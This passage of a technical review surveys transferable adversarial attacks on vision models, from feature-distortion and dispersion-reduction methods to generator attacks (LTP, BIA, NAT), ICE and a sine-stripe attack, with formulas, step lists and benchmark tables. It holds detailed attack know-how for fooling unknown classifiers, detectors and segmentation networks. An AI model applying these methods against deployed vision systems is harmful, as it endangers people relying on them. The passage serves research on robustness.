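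Naseer and colleagues based part of their case on two existing attacks that raise the cross-entropy in small steps. As the plain version took more steps, it distorted internal features less and transferred less well from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4. The version with momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step, maintained both its distortion and its transfer. This is only a correlation, but it suggested maximising the distortion directly. Gu and colleagues credit earlier work in 2018 by Zhou and colleagues with showing that a larger feature distance improves transfer. Zhou and colleagues' attack still included a loss based on labels, which Naseer and colleagues dropped.

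Let F(x) be the response of the surrogate's chosen layer to the picture x. The attacker maximises

D(x′) = ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖², with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The surrogate is VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, and the layer is conv3-3, the last convolutional layer in the third of the network's five blocks. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, its response consists of about 800,000 numbers. The attack works as follows:

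1. Pass the clean picture through VGG-16 and record the response at conv3-3.
2. Add random noise to the picture.
3. Pass the altered picture through the network and compute the distance D from the recorded response.
4. Move every pixel in the direction that increases D, then clip the result back into the budget.
5. Return to step 3, for up to 100 rounds.

The noise in step 2 is essential. If J is the matrix describing how each internal response changes with each pixel, the gradient of the distance is

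∇D(x′) = 2Jᵀ(F(x′) − F(x)).

At the clean picture, the difference in brackets is zero, so the whole gradient is zero and no pixel would change. The clean picture is the lowest point of the function that the attack maximizes. Suppose a picture has one pixel and the layer's response is three times its value. A change of δ then gives D = 9δ², with a gradient of 18δ. If δ starts at 0, the attack leaves it there, but it increases δ from a start of 1 and decreases it from a start of −1. The noise therefore lets the attack start and influences its direction.

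### Results on classifiers, a detector and a segmentation network

The next table shows accuracy after the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16. The diverse-inputs attack is a label-based method that uses momentum to increase the cross-entropy loss while randomly resizing and padding the image.

| Victim | No attack | Fast Feature Fool | Diverse inputs | Representation distortion |
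|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 95.3% | 61.7% | 12.9% | 5.1% |
| Inception-v4 | 97.7% | 60.8% | 15.2% | 6.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 96.1% | 72.8% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 100.0% | 76.1% | 19.7% | 13.6% |
| VGG-19 | 85.5% | 44.0% | 0.6% | 4.5% |

The feature attack beats the label-based one on every victim except VGG-19, a close relative of the surrogate. Its advantage on Inception-v3 is about 8 points. The choice of surrogate made a bigger difference. When Naseer and colleagues ran the momentum attack, Inception-v3's accuracy was 43.5% with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and 16.9% with VGG-16. Much of the low figure of 5.1% may therefore be due to VGG-16 rather than the feature objective. The feature attack took up to 100 steps and the label-based attacks took ten, but the label-based attacks had reached full strength on Inception-v3 by the tenth step.

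The other victims perform different tasks. Naseer and colleagues tested RetinaNet, an object detector, on the 40,500 validation pictures of MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. They measured its mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when the detector finds more of the objects and lower when it draws false boxes. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The attack lowered the score from 53.78 to 22.75 at a budget of 8 and to 5.16 at 16. SegNet, a segmentation network, labelled 79.70% of pixels correctly in 233 frames of driving video from the CamVid dataset. The attack lowered this to 52.48% at a budget of 8 and to 32.59% at 16.

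These losses are large, but the experiments with RetinaNet and SegNet did not compare the attack with random noise or a label-based attack. They show that perturbations from an ImageNet classifier can disrupt both tasks, but not how much the feature objective contributed.

Naseer and colleagues describe the results as cross-dataset transfer, which is correct in the sense that the surrogate was trained on ImageNet and the victims were trained for their tasks on other data. The attacker computes each perturbation on the same image that the victim will receive, whether it comes from MS-COCO or CamVid. Nothing learned from one set of images has to work on another, as it does when a generator trained on paintings perturbs photographs. The experiments test whether disrupting ImageNet features in a given image also disrupts the features that the victim uses, some of which may come from ImageNet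 pretraining.

### Self-supervised perturbation

In *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) reused the attack to train a defence network that cleans perturbed images before they reach the victim model. They called the attack self-supervised perturbation because the training signal comes from the surrogate's own features instead of human labels. The objective hardly changed, though the attack's definition now allows other distance measures, such as the cosine of the angle between the two responses, and a step size separate from the budget. The attack still starts from noise, and the published figures for RetinaNet and SegNet are identical to those of 2018.

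In the 2020 experiments, after the diverse-inputs attack from VGG-16, the correct label was Inception-v3's first choice for 14.7% of pictures and among its top five for 38.8%. After self-supervised perturbation, these figures were 5.3% and 11.0%. To explain the difference, Naseer and colleagues suggest that an attack on labels tends to push a picture into a neighbouring class, while an attack on features moves it further from the original one. This could help against a victim with a different list of classes, because a small move across one of the surrogate's class boundaries may not change the victim's prediction.

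### Dispersion reduction

Dispersion reduction flattens the features instead of pushing them away from their clean values, as representation distortion does. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, compared this to lowering the contrast of a photograph until the objects in it are hard to make out. Their attack minimises the standard deviation of all the activations in one middle layer. This objective doesn't compare the features with their clean values, and it normally has a non-zero gradient at the clean picture, so the attack can start there without added noise.

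An invented example with four internal responses shows how the two objectives differ. Suppose the right class's score equals the first response, and a rival class's score is a quarter of the first response plus half of each of the other three.

| | Responses | Squared distance from clean | Standard deviation | Right class | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (6, 2, 1, 3) | 0 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
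| Flattened halfway | (4.5, 2.5, 2, 3) | 3.5 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| First response raised | (9, 2, 1, 3) | 9 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 5.3 |

Flattening changes the prediction, but the squared distance is largest in the last row, where the perturbation has strengthened the evidence for the right class. Gu and colleagues make a related criticism of attacks that distort features indiscriminately, saying these attacks tend to overfit the surrogate and get stuck in local optima.

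Lu and colleagues give a more general argument for flattening. If each class's score is a weighted sum of the responses, a small flattening step changes the correct class's score in proportion to −Cov(w, a)/Std(a), where w is the list of that class's weights and a is the list of responses. The score falls whenever stronger responses have larger weights. This doesn't guarantee a wrong prediction, because the other classes' scores can fall too.

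Lu and colleagues attacked five detectors from three surrogates at a budget of 16. Dispersion reduction lowered average precision to 12.8 on images from MS-COCO and PASCAL VOC, compared with 16.7 for the best label-based attack. But the 16.7 averages two settings of the label-based attack, one of which ran for only 20 steps. With 100 steps, the number used for dispersion reduction, the label-based attack averages 14.7, which cuts the lead from 3.9 points to 1.9. For segmentation, the reported overlap between predicted and true regions is 20.0 under dispersion reduction and 25.9 under the label-based attack, and the same correction cuts that lead from 5.9 points to about 3.3.

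The advantage was even smaller in a later test by Zhang and colleagues, who attacked nine classifiers trained on other datasets to recognize fine-grained categories such as bird species. Average accuracy was 84.1% after a plain label-based attack on each picture, 80.8% after dispersion reduction and 48.7% after self-supervised perturbation. Against these classifiers, moving features away from their clean values worked far better than flattening them, despite the weakness in the invented example. Success against detectors was evidently a poor predictor of success against classifiers with unfamiliar classes.

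### Dependence on VGG features

Naseer and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their attack did not work well with Inception and ResNet surrogates because it could not produce enough distortion within the budget. Their results were also weaker on CIFAR-10, where they replaced VGG-16 with a small network trained on that dataset. At a budget of 8, their attack reduced a residual network's accuracy to 24.0%, while the momentum attack reduced it to 16.6%.

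By 2020 they had a tentative explanation, based on earlier suggestions that VGG's first layers behave like those of networks trained to resist adversarial examples. In support, they found that perturbations computed from ResNet-50's features transferred better when ResNet-50 had been trained this way, while those computed from VGG-16's features transferred well without such training.

Dispersion reduction depends less on VGG. Its published detector scores average 9.8 with VGG-16 as the surrogate, 11.1 with ResNet-152 and 17.5 with Inception-v3. The best label-based attack, with 100 steps, gives the same order, with averages of 11.9, 13.7 and 18.6. VGG-16 was therefore a good surrogate for both kinds of attack on these detectors.

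The attacker must also choose a layer. In the 2020 experiments, attacks on conv3-3 transferred best of any VGG-16 layer, and Lu and colleagues also found that middle layers worked best. They point out that the budget limits how much an attack can reduce the variation in early layers' responses, while late layers' responses vary little to begin with. They suggest choosing the layer where the standard deviation of the responses falls most during the attack, which an attacker can measure on the surrogate alone.

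### The cost of attacking each picture

A 100-step attack runs each image forward and backward through the surrogate 100 times, which is about four million pairs of passes for the 40,500 MS-COCO images. Some attacks may need fewer steps. Against several detectors, dispersion reduction with 20 steps did more damage than the label-based attacks with 500.

A trained generator avoids nearly all of this computation, and the extra computation doesn't always make an attack stronger. Naseer and colleagues compared self-supervised perturbation with their fooling-gap generator on Mask R-CNN, another detector, whose average precision on clean MS-COCO pictures was 59.5. At a budget of 8, the per-image attack lowered it to 31.8 and the generator, trained on ImageNet, lowered it to 35.2. At a budget of 16, the generator was stronger, lowering it to 8.1 compared with 9.7 for the per-image attack. The per-image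 attack used VGG-16 as its surrogate and the generator used ResNet-152, so these results don't settle which objective is better. But they show that an attacker could get similar results without optimising every picture separately, which is a practical reason to train a generator on the feature distance itself.

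## Training a generator against middle-layer features

Nakka and Salzmann (2021) and Zhang et al. (2022) kept the generator but computed its loss from a middle layer of the surrogate instead of from its final scores.

Both groups attributed poor transfer to training the generator on the surrogate's final scores. Such a generator learns patterns that push images across the boundaries between ImageNet's classes, but a bird classifier has different boundaries. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected any loss on the last layer, including relativistic cross-entropy, to overfit to the dataset used to train both the surrogate and the generator. The 2019 work on the fooling gap illustrates this concern, since every perturbed example in it was labeled "jigsaw puzzle". A pattern that an ImageNet network classifies as a jigsaw puzzle will fool a network without that class only if it also disrupts more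 general features.

### The feature-separation loss

Let f(x) be the response of the surrogate's chosen layer to the clean picture x, and let x̂ be the generator's output after clipping to the budget. Nakka and Salzmann train the generator to maximise

L = ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖².

Later papers call this attack LTP. It uses the same squared distance as neural representation distortion, but the attacker adjusts the generator's parameters instead of the pixels of one picture. The attack needs no starting noise because an untrained generator already alters its input, so the gradient does not start at zero.

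The generator was far stronger than a short per-image attack with the same loss. At a budget of 10, the generator changed 86.8% of the labels given by other ImageNet classifiers, while the per-image attack, which Nakka and Salzmann ran for ten steps on each picture, changed 41.8%. This comparison probably overstates the gap, because ten steps is few for this kind of attack, and Naseer and colleagues allowed up to 100. Still, a generator has to find changes that work on thousands of pictures, which should make it less likely to rely on the peculiarities of any one of them.

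### Evidence that networks share middle-layer features

To compare filters, Nakka and Salzmann searched for the image that most increased each filter's average response. Middle-layer filters resembled each other even in networks trained for different tasks. The filters that an attack disrupted most in ResNet-152 also resembled those it disrupted most in VGG-16. This fits the finding that a generator trained against ResNet-152 changed 99.1% of VGG-16's labels.

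Nakka and Salzmann also measured the resemblance on 500 ImageNet pictures with centred kernel alignment, a score between 0 and 1 that is high when two layers treat the same pairs of pictures as similar. The layers they chose to attack in VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 scored 0.75, and those in ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 scored 0.76.

These scores don't single out the middle layers as clearly as the argument requires. An earlier pair of layers in ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 scored 0.83, and the last pair scored 0.74. With VGG-16, the last pair scored only 0.45, which suggests a reason to avoid late layers, but an early pair scored 0.71. The case against early layers depends more on the perturbation budget, because Nakka and Salzmann found that disrupting those layers took larger perturbations. All three networks were trained on ImageNet, so the scores compare architectures, not training datasets.

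Among the image collections used to train the attack, comics and paintings produced features in DenseNet-121 close to those of ImageNet photographs, while chest X-rays produced features further away. Generators trained on X-rays were therefore predicted to transfer less well to ImageNet classifiers.

### Results by attack-training dataset

Nakka and Salzmann tested this with five ImageNet classifiers, using each in turn as the surrogate and the other four as victims. The table gives average fooling rates over these 20 pairs at a budget of 10, calculated from their results. (Their own averages for comics, paintings and X-rays also count each surrogate as a victim, which raises the feature-separation figures by 2 to 5 points.)

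| Attack-training images | Ordinary generator | Relativistic generator | Feature-separation generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.5% | 76.5% | 86.8% |
| Comics | 71.3% | 75.8% | 88.6% |
| Paintings | 66.5% | 71.3% | 85.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 37.8% | 37.2% | 56.7% |

The feature loss leads in every row, and its lead over the relativistic loss grows from 10 points with ImageNet photographs to almost 20 with X-rays. This pattern is consistent with the feature loss depending less on the training images, though part of it may be a ceiling effect, since a generator that already changes 87% of labels has little room to improve. The feature-separation generator does still depend on its training images. As predicted, it did worse when trained on X-rays, by 30 points.

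The number of training images seems to matter less than their type. With SqueezeNet as the surrogate, fooling rates levelled off at around 5,000 ImageNet images for all three losses.

When Nakka and Salzmann replaced the ImageNet surrogate with the X-ray network ChestXNet, the feature-separation generator changed 60.4% of ImageNet classifiers' labels after training on X-rays and 70.7% after training on paintings. The ordinary generator changed 68.0% after training on paintings, 2.7 points less. Nakka and Salzmann emphasised an average lead of 18.5 points over the relativistic loss, but that was a weaker baseline here than the ordinary generator.

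Object detectors were a further test of whether the disrupted features are general. The attacks targeted four versions of the detector SSD, each built on a different network. Their average precision was 62.7 on clean pictures. At a budget of 16, feature-separation generators lowered this to 9.3 after training on ImageNet and 10.0 after training on comics. Relativistic generators lowered it to 14.4 and 21.1, respectively. Training on comics instead of photographs weakened the relativistic attack by almost 7 points and barely affected the feature attack. The feature attack was not always stronger, though. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ImageNet as the training data, the relativistic generator did slightly better.

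### Beyond ImageNet Attack

The basic attack of Zhang and colleagues, usually shortened to BIA, measures the angle between the clean and perturbed responses instead of the distance. It trains the generator to minimise the cosine similarity

cos(f(x′), f(x)) = f(x′)·f(x) / (‖f(x′)‖ ‖f(x)‖),

where each response is one long list covering every channel and every position in the layer. A channel holds the responses of one filter across the picture. The cosine is 1 when the two lists are proportional. In VGG-16 the attacked responses are never negative, so the cosine can fall no lower than 0, which happens when no response is active in both lists.

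The attack has two optional additions. Domain-agnostic attention changes how much each position counts. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some channels of VGG-16 picked out the bird in a photograph while others responded to the wrong places. They reasoned that averaging over all the channels should cancel many of these errors, much as combining several models often beats using one. The weight of a position is

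A = |sum of the responses of all C channels at that position| / C,

computed from the clean picture. They multiply both the clean and the perturbed responses by this weight before taking the cosine.

Here is an invented example with two channels and two positions. Channel 1 responds only to the object, while channel 2 is uninformative and responds equally to the object and the background. Each pair in the table gives the responses of channels 1 and 2.

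| | Object position | Background position | Squared distance | Cosine | Cosine with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (4, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All responses doubled | (8, 4) | (0, 4) | 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Object response removed | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 16 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Background altered | (4, 2) | (6, 0) | 40 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

For the third row, multiplying matching responses and adding the products gives 4·0 + 2·2 + 0·0 + 2·2 = 8. The two lists have lengths √24 and √8, so the cosine is 8 / (√24 · √8) = 0.58.

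Doubling every response keeps their proportions the same, so the cosine stays at 1, but the squared distance rises to 24. This change would therefore improve the score under the feature-separation loss but not under BIA's loss. Without attention, however, both losses give a better score for altering the background than for removing the object.

The attention weights are (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 at the object and (0 + 2) / 2 = 1 in the background. Because the weight multiplies both lists, the object's responses count nine times as much as the background's in the sums. Removing the object now lowers the cosine to 0.47, while altering the background lowers it only to 0.90, so training strongly favors attacking the object.

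This works only if the average response is higher on the object. Zhang and colleagues support this assumption with pictures. On a photograph of a car, the attention map from an ImageNet VGG-16 looked much like one from a network trained to recognise cars. They also found that the internal features of generators trained with attention responded more to the body of an aircraft and less to the sky around it.

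### Random normalisation

The other addition deals with pixel statistics. Datasets differ in average brightness and in contrast. For example, the standard deviation of ImageNet's pixel values is about twice that of SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Zhang and colleagues imitate such differences during training by passing both the clean and the perturbed picture through

RN(x) = σ · (x − μ′) / σ′ + μ.

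Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The constants μ and σ are the usual ImageNet mean and standard deviation, roughly 0.45 and 0.23. The attacker draws μ′ and σ′ from normal distributions with means 0.50 and 0.75, respectively, each with a standard deviation of 0.08.

ImageNet networks normally begin by subtracting μ and dividing by σ. This cancels the outer part of the formula, so the surrogate effectively works on (x − μ′) / σ′. With σ′ at 0.75, the picture has about 30% of its usual contrast. The perturbation shrinks by the same factor, so the generator must also learn perturbations that disturb the features even when fainter. That could improve transfer even if the altered pictures resembled no real dataset.

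When Zhang and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images, the attack became weaker. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the average accuracy of bird, car and aircraft classifiers after the attack rose from 58.7% to 62.3%. Random normalisation instead lowered it to 47.8%. They explain that these ordinary augmentations hardly change the overall distribution of pixel values.

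Attention helped more against the bird, car and aircraft classifiers, while random normalisation helped more against classifiers of small pictures, such as those in CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues give two possible reasons for the small-picture result. These classifiers rescale their inputs with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, unlike ImageNet networks, and random normalisation narrows that difference. The pictures' low resolution also makes middle-layer features coarser, which may widen the gap from ImageNet.

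Combining attention with random normalisation does not always work better. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the combination lowered accuracy on the bird, car and aircraft classifiers to 35.8%, compared with 41.6% for attention alone and 38.7% for random normalisation alone. With DenseNet-169, it was less effective. Visualisations suggest that random normalisation strengthens VGG-16's response to the object but weakens DenseNet-169's, which would make that response a poorer guide for attention.

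### Choosing the layer

Zhang and colleagues trained generators against layers at different depths and found that the best depth depended on the victim. In general, shallow and middle layers transferred better to other datasets, and deep layers transferred better to other ImageNet models. ResNet-152, whose layers form five stages, shows the pattern clearly:

| Layer attacked in ResNet-152 | Victims on which it worked best |
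|---|---|
| End of stage 2 (shallow) | Classifiers of small pictures, such as CIFAR-10 |
| End of stage 3 (middle) | Bird, car and aircraft classifiers |
| End of stage 5 (deep) | Other ImageNet classifiers |

This comparison is the best direct support for their objection to last-layer losses. It changes the depth of the attacked layer but keeps the loss, surrogate and training images the same, and the deeper attack does better on ImageNet but worse elsewhere. This shows the kind of overfitting they predicted, although the comparison does not test the last layer's class scores.

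Nakka and Salzmann had made a similar comparison with 10,000 training pictures from ImageNet, comics or paintings, attacking about five layers in each surrogate. The first and last layers worked less well than those between them, even when the victims were ImageNet classifiers. This conflicts with the table's result for stage 5, which may be because the two groups used different losses. Both groups' results still favor middle layers for attacks on other datasets. Nakka and Salzmann's best layer in ResNet-152 was in stage 4, one stage deeper than the layer that Zhang and colleagues found best for birds, cars and aircraft. In VGG-16, three methods use nearly the same layer. The per-image attack of Naseer and colleagues uses conv3-3, BIA uses the pooling layer after it, and feature separation uses conv4-1, the next convolutional layer.

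Nakka and Salzmann found that for each surrogate, the same layer was almost always best, whatever the victim or the training images. The one exception was attacking detectors with VGG-16 as the surrogate. An attacker who can't test the victim could therefore choose the layer once, using any other model as a stand-in. The ResNet-152 results suggest that the stand-in should come from outside ImageNet if the victim does.

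How general a layer's features are also depends on the surrogate's training. Zhang and colleagues replaced the ImageNet surrogate with a bird classifier and trained the generator on 5,794 pictures of birds. The resulting attack lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.8% to only 82.6%. Relativistic cross-entropy lowered it to 83.6%, so the middle layer gave almost no advantage. With ImageNet surrogates, BIA had lowered it to between 57.4% and 72.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker should train on a large dataset. But the experiment also narrowed the subject matter and changed the surrogate, and Nakka and Salzmann's generators needed only about 5,000 varied photographs, so the bird dataset's narrow range may matter more than its size.

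### Frequency-based supervision

In *FACL-Attack*, Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024) refined BIA by splitting pictures into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Following earlier work on training classifiers for unfamiliar datasets, they assumed that the low and high bands vary between datasets, while the middle band carries content that datasets share.

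They apply the assumption to both the training pictures and the loss. For half of the pictures, they add random noise and rescale the low and high frequencies by up to 1% before passing the pictures to the generator. They also add a loss term that makes the clean and perturbed features differ in the middle band and stay similar in the low and high bands.

Yang and colleagues tested nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers, with VGG-16 as the surrogate. Average accuracy was 49.7% after their own run of BIA and 44.1% after the full method. Each change alone achieved most of the improvement. The frequency theory has weaker support than the method. When they randomised only the middle band, which should be preserved according to the theory, accuracy was 48.2%, still slightly below BIA's. They suggest that the added noise may be responsible. Randomising the low and high bands instead gave 46.2%,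 about 2 points lower than randomising the middle band.

BIA with attention scored 40.7% (lower is better), beating the frequency method without attention. Adding attention to the frequency method gave 38.5%. Adding random normalisation made the frequency method worse, at 50.1%, perhaps because both techniques alter the training pictures at random.

### Attacking one channel at a time

Nakka returned to the problem with Alexandre Alahi in *NAT* (August 2025). They had noticed that feature-separation and BIA generators add almost the same circular pattern to every picture. To find out why, they measured how much a feature-separation attack changed each of the 512 channels in the attacked layer of VGG-16. One channel changed a great deal and a handful changed moderately, but about 424 (83%) hardly changed. The eight channels that changed most all responded to similar circular textures.

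The attack therefore depends on how much the victim relies on that one kind of texture. In 2021, Nakka and Salzmann saw that their perturbations affected a few filters and suppressed or spared the rest, but they presented these patterns as highly transferable. Nakka and Alahi treat the same behaviour as a weakness, and suggest that a single perturbation can't disrupt every concept at once because the goals conflict. The squared distance also favours large changes to a few responses, because moving one response by 10 adds 100 to the loss, while moving ten responses by 1 each adds 10.

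Their remedy is to train a separate generator for each channel j, maximising

‖fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x̂)‖²,

where fⱼ is the response of that channel alone. (They call a channel a "neuron", hence the name Neuron Attack for Transferability.) Training all 512 generators fully would cost too much. They first gave each one 15 minutes on about 3% of ImageNet, which adds up to 128 hours, then kept the 40 that best fooled DenseNet-121 and trained those on the whole training set.

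The top-ranked generator did much better against ImageNet classifiers than either whole-layer attack when each attempt used one perturbed image. All the generators in the table used VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10.

| Victims | Feature separation | BIA | One channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 71.5% | 64.8% | 84.0% |
| 7 transformers | 15.5% | 18.9% | 25.0% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 35.4% | 32.7% | 53.6% |

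The transformer row also shows a limit of general features, since feature separation was no better there than the ordinary and relativistic generators. VGG-16 seems to share its circular textures much less with transformers than with other convolutional networks.

One of the 40 generators, which attacks only channel 241, produces a pattern much like those of the whole-layer attacks. If those attacks really depend on one concept, this generator should work about as well as they do. On twelve of the convolutional networks, its fooling rate averages 68.1%, compared with 70.6% for feature separation on the same networks. The generator for channel 391 averages 84.7%, so training with the whole-layer loss appears to have converged on a mediocre channel when better ones were available.

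Some of the improvement comes from selection, since the whole-layer attacks did not pick the best of 512 candidates. Those attacks also used other models for tuning, but only to choose a layer. DenseNet-121, which ranked the candidates, was also one of the victims. Nakka and Alahi repeated the ranking with ResNet-152 and with VGG-16 itself, and the top-ranked generator still beat the earlier attacks. They used only one surrogate and one layer, and some of the chosen channels respond to similar patterns.

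The generators also fail on different pictures, so an attacker can try several generators. The fooling rate on convolutional networks rises to 93.9% if success means that any of ten perturbed versions of a picture works. This test is looser than a single-attempt transfer test, because the attacker has to submit the same picture repeatedly.

The advantage is less certain against victims trained on other datasets. With one attempt, the top-ranked generator lowered the average accuracy of the nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers to 40.9%, compared with 50.1% for feature separation and 50.9% for BIA. But *NAT* omits BIA with attention from this comparison, and Zhang and colleagues had reported 40.7% for that method with the same surrogate and budget. Attacking one well-chosen channel was therefore no better on these victims than weighting the whole layer by attention.

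## Broader sources for the attack, from several datasets to self-supervised models

Most of the attacks described so far learn from one surrogate trained on one dataset, usually ImageNet. Some researchers think this limits transfer more than the choice of loss does, so they have added datasets or surrogates, or chosen surrogates trained on something other than class labels.

### An attacker who knows nothing about the victim

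In what Qin and colleagues call the generalised transferable attack, an attacker intercepts a picture on its way to an unknown classifier. The picture may be of any size and may belong to a class that none of the attacker's own models recognises. The attacker has several labelled datasets and at least one classifier trained on each, and succeeds if the unknown classifier's prediction changes.

An attack based on ordinary cross-entropy needs a label for the picture, which this attacker doesn't have. Qin and colleagues replace cross-entropy with entropy, which depends only on the surrogate's own probabilities p(i):

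H = −Σᵢ p(i) log p(i).

Entropy is high when the surrogate's probabilities are spread evenly across classes. With three classes, probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% give an entropy of 0.38, and equal probabilities give the maximum, 1.10. But a confident mistake has low entropy. If the attack changed the first set of probabilities to 2%, 96% and 2%, the prediction would change but the entropy would fall to 0.20. Raising the entropy of an ordinary classifier is therefore an imperfect way to cause errors.

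### Image Classification Eraser

Qin and colleagues' solution is to train a special surrogate on which raising the entropy does cause errors in other models. They call the method Image Classification Eraser (ICE). The surrogate contains only convolutional and pooling layers before its output, so it accepts pictures of any size. It has 1,000 outputs, which don't correspond to any real classes. Training repeats these steps 50,000 times:

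1. Draw 64 labelled pictures from each source dataset.
2. Pass them through the special surrogate and change their pixels in a single step that raises the entropy of its output.
3. Give the changed pictures to the ordinary classifiers trained on the same dataset, and measure their cross-entropy on the true labels.
4. Adjust the special surrogate's parameters so that the step in 2 would have produced a higher cross-entropy in 3.

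The ordinary classifiers stand in for unknown victims. Step 3 can use true labels because the attacker has the source datasets; only the attack on a new picture must work without them. The special surrogate is trained only to have useful gradients and never learns to classify, which makes it a kind of perturbation generator.

Qin and colleagues attack a new picture by raising the entropy in ten small steps and then pushing every changed pixel to the edge of the budget, which is 15 in their experiments. For example, changes of 3, −9 and 12 become 15, −15 and 15. With CIFAR-10 as the only source, ICE succeeded on 69.3% of CIFAR-100 pictures with this final step and 26.0% without it. An older momentum attack reached 47.7% without it, partly because momentum already produces larger average changes. Qin and colleagues therefore gave the older attacks the same final step.

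### Results on held-out datasets

The main experiments use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two parts of ImageNet that share no classes. Qin and colleagues held out each dataset in turn and trained the attack on the other three. They also attacked bird classifiers with CIFAR-10 as the only source, and public ImageNet classifiers using pictures from 392 classes outside the two parts. The table gives average success rates on pictures that the victim models classified correctly before the attack.

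| Victims' dataset | One-step attack | Universal pattern | Fooling-gap generators | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 56.2% | 64.0% | 59.2% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.6% | 41.2% | 38.6% | 52.1% |
| ImageNet, 351 classes | 72.7% | 72.9% | 55.1% | 77.4% |
| ImageNet, 257 classes | 75.1% | 72.8% | 68.8% | 85.1% |
| Birds | 23.2% | 32.2% | 59.7% | 67.3% |
| ImageNet, 392 other classes | 7.7% | 18.0% | 21.2% | 33.7% |

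ICE leads in every row, but the comparison with the fooling-gap generators somewhat favours it. Qin and colleagues trained a separate generator on each source dataset and averaged the resulting perturbations. ICE and the universal pattern were each trained on all the datasets together, which makes the universal pattern the fairer comparison.

The held-out datasets are also more similar to the source datasets than they may seem. When one part of ImageNet is the target, the other is among the sources, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain pictures of the same size. The bird experiment is a harder test, and ICE still leads there by almost 8 points.

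Many of the victims were weak, and those trained on the two parts of ImageNet classified only 32% to 47% of clean pictures correctly. ICE did better on these than on any others except the CIFAR-100 victims. It succeeded about half the time on the CIFAR-10 victims, which had a clean accuracy of 80% to 93%. It succeeded a third of the time against the public ImageNet classifiers, although those also take much larger pictures than the source datasets contain. Qin and colleagues didn't test random noise as a baseline, so some of the success on the weaker victims may be due to the size of the perturbation alone.

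ICE was also less effective against object detectors. It lowered the average precision of Mask R-CNN from 38.0 to 28.8, while the fooling-gap generators lowered it to 25.9 and the universal pattern to 23.8.

### Three sine waves

Qin and colleagues found that ICE's perturbations had much the same regular texture on every picture, whatever the picture's dataset or size. When they broke the perturbations down into spatial frequencies, one sine wave stood out from the rest in each of the red, green and blue channels.

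They then built an attack from three sine waves alone. The perturbation in channel j at pixel (X, Y) is

Zⱼ = sin(aⱼX + bⱼY + cⱼ).

The numbers aⱼ and bⱼ set the wave's frequency and direction, and cⱼ shifts it sideways. The frequency is √(aⱼ² + bⱼ²) / 2π cycles per pixel. For example, if aⱼ and bⱼ are both 0.8, the wave runs diagonally at 0.18 cycles per pixel, so it repeats about every 5.6 pixels. The optimised waves were usually close to this frequency and direction.

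The attack has nine parameters. Qin and colleagues adjust them to raise the cross-entropy of the source classifiers, much as they train ICE, but without a special surrogate. At test time they again change every pixel by the maximum the budget allows, so the victim model receives hard-edged stripes. Adding the stripes to a new picture takes almost no computation.

This Sine Attack beat ICE in four of the six rows of the table above, by up to 12 points, and trailed by about 2 points or less in the other two. It was also the strongest attack on Mask R-CNN, lowering its average precision to 20.3. It did especially well with few sources, as the average success rates on CIFAR-100 show:

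| Source datasets | Universal pattern | Fooling-gap generators | ICE | Sine Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.6% | 67.8% | 69.3% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10 and 351 ImageNet classes | 70.1% | 65.5% | 73.5% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10 and 257 ImageNet classes | 68.3% | 65.2% | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| All three | 64.0% | 59.2% | 80.5% | 79.8% |

The ICE column shows that ICE benefited from broader sources, going from hardly better than the older attacks with one dataset to far ahead of them with three. But the Sine Attack did as well with CIFAR-10 alone as ICE did with all three datasets, and gained nothing from the others. The extra datasets seem to have helped ICE find a simple pattern that an attacker could have found with one. Qin and colleagues suggest that ICE's more complicated noise helps during training but generalises less well.

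### What the stripes imply about general features

The best perturbation for ICE barely depends on the picture. Qin and colleagues took the noise computed for each of 1,000 CIFAR-100 pictures and added it to the other 999. The success rate was 78.7%, compared with 80.5% when every picture had its own noise. On the 257 ImageNet classes, noise from other pictures did better than a picture's own, at 90.4% against 85.1%. Noise computed for pictures from one dataset also worked on another. If the attack worked by removing the features that identify an object, the best perturbation should vary with the picture. "Eraser" is therefore a misleading name, since the attack seems to drown out the useful evidence more than it removes it.

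This result counts against the idea that successful cross-dataset attacks must disrupt features that are meaningful to people, because diagonal stripes have no obvious connection with birds or aircraft. It is consistent with the weaker claim that networks share responses to textures, since stripes are a texture. The same frequency worked on pictures 32 and 224 pixels wide, even though an object fills far more pixels in the larger ones. That suggests the shared weakness lies in filters that cover a few pixels at a time. The result also fits Mopuri and Garg's idea that a pattern can overwhelm useful responses with spurious ones, but Qin and colleagues didn't measure the victim networks' internal responses, so the explanation is still a guess.

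### Surrogates trained without labels

Self-supervised training can also broaden what a surrogate learns, without adding any pictures. A classifier only has to learn what separates its classes, and may ignore everything else in the picture. A self-supervised network has to solve a task built from the pictures themselves, which could lead it to represent more of what they contain.

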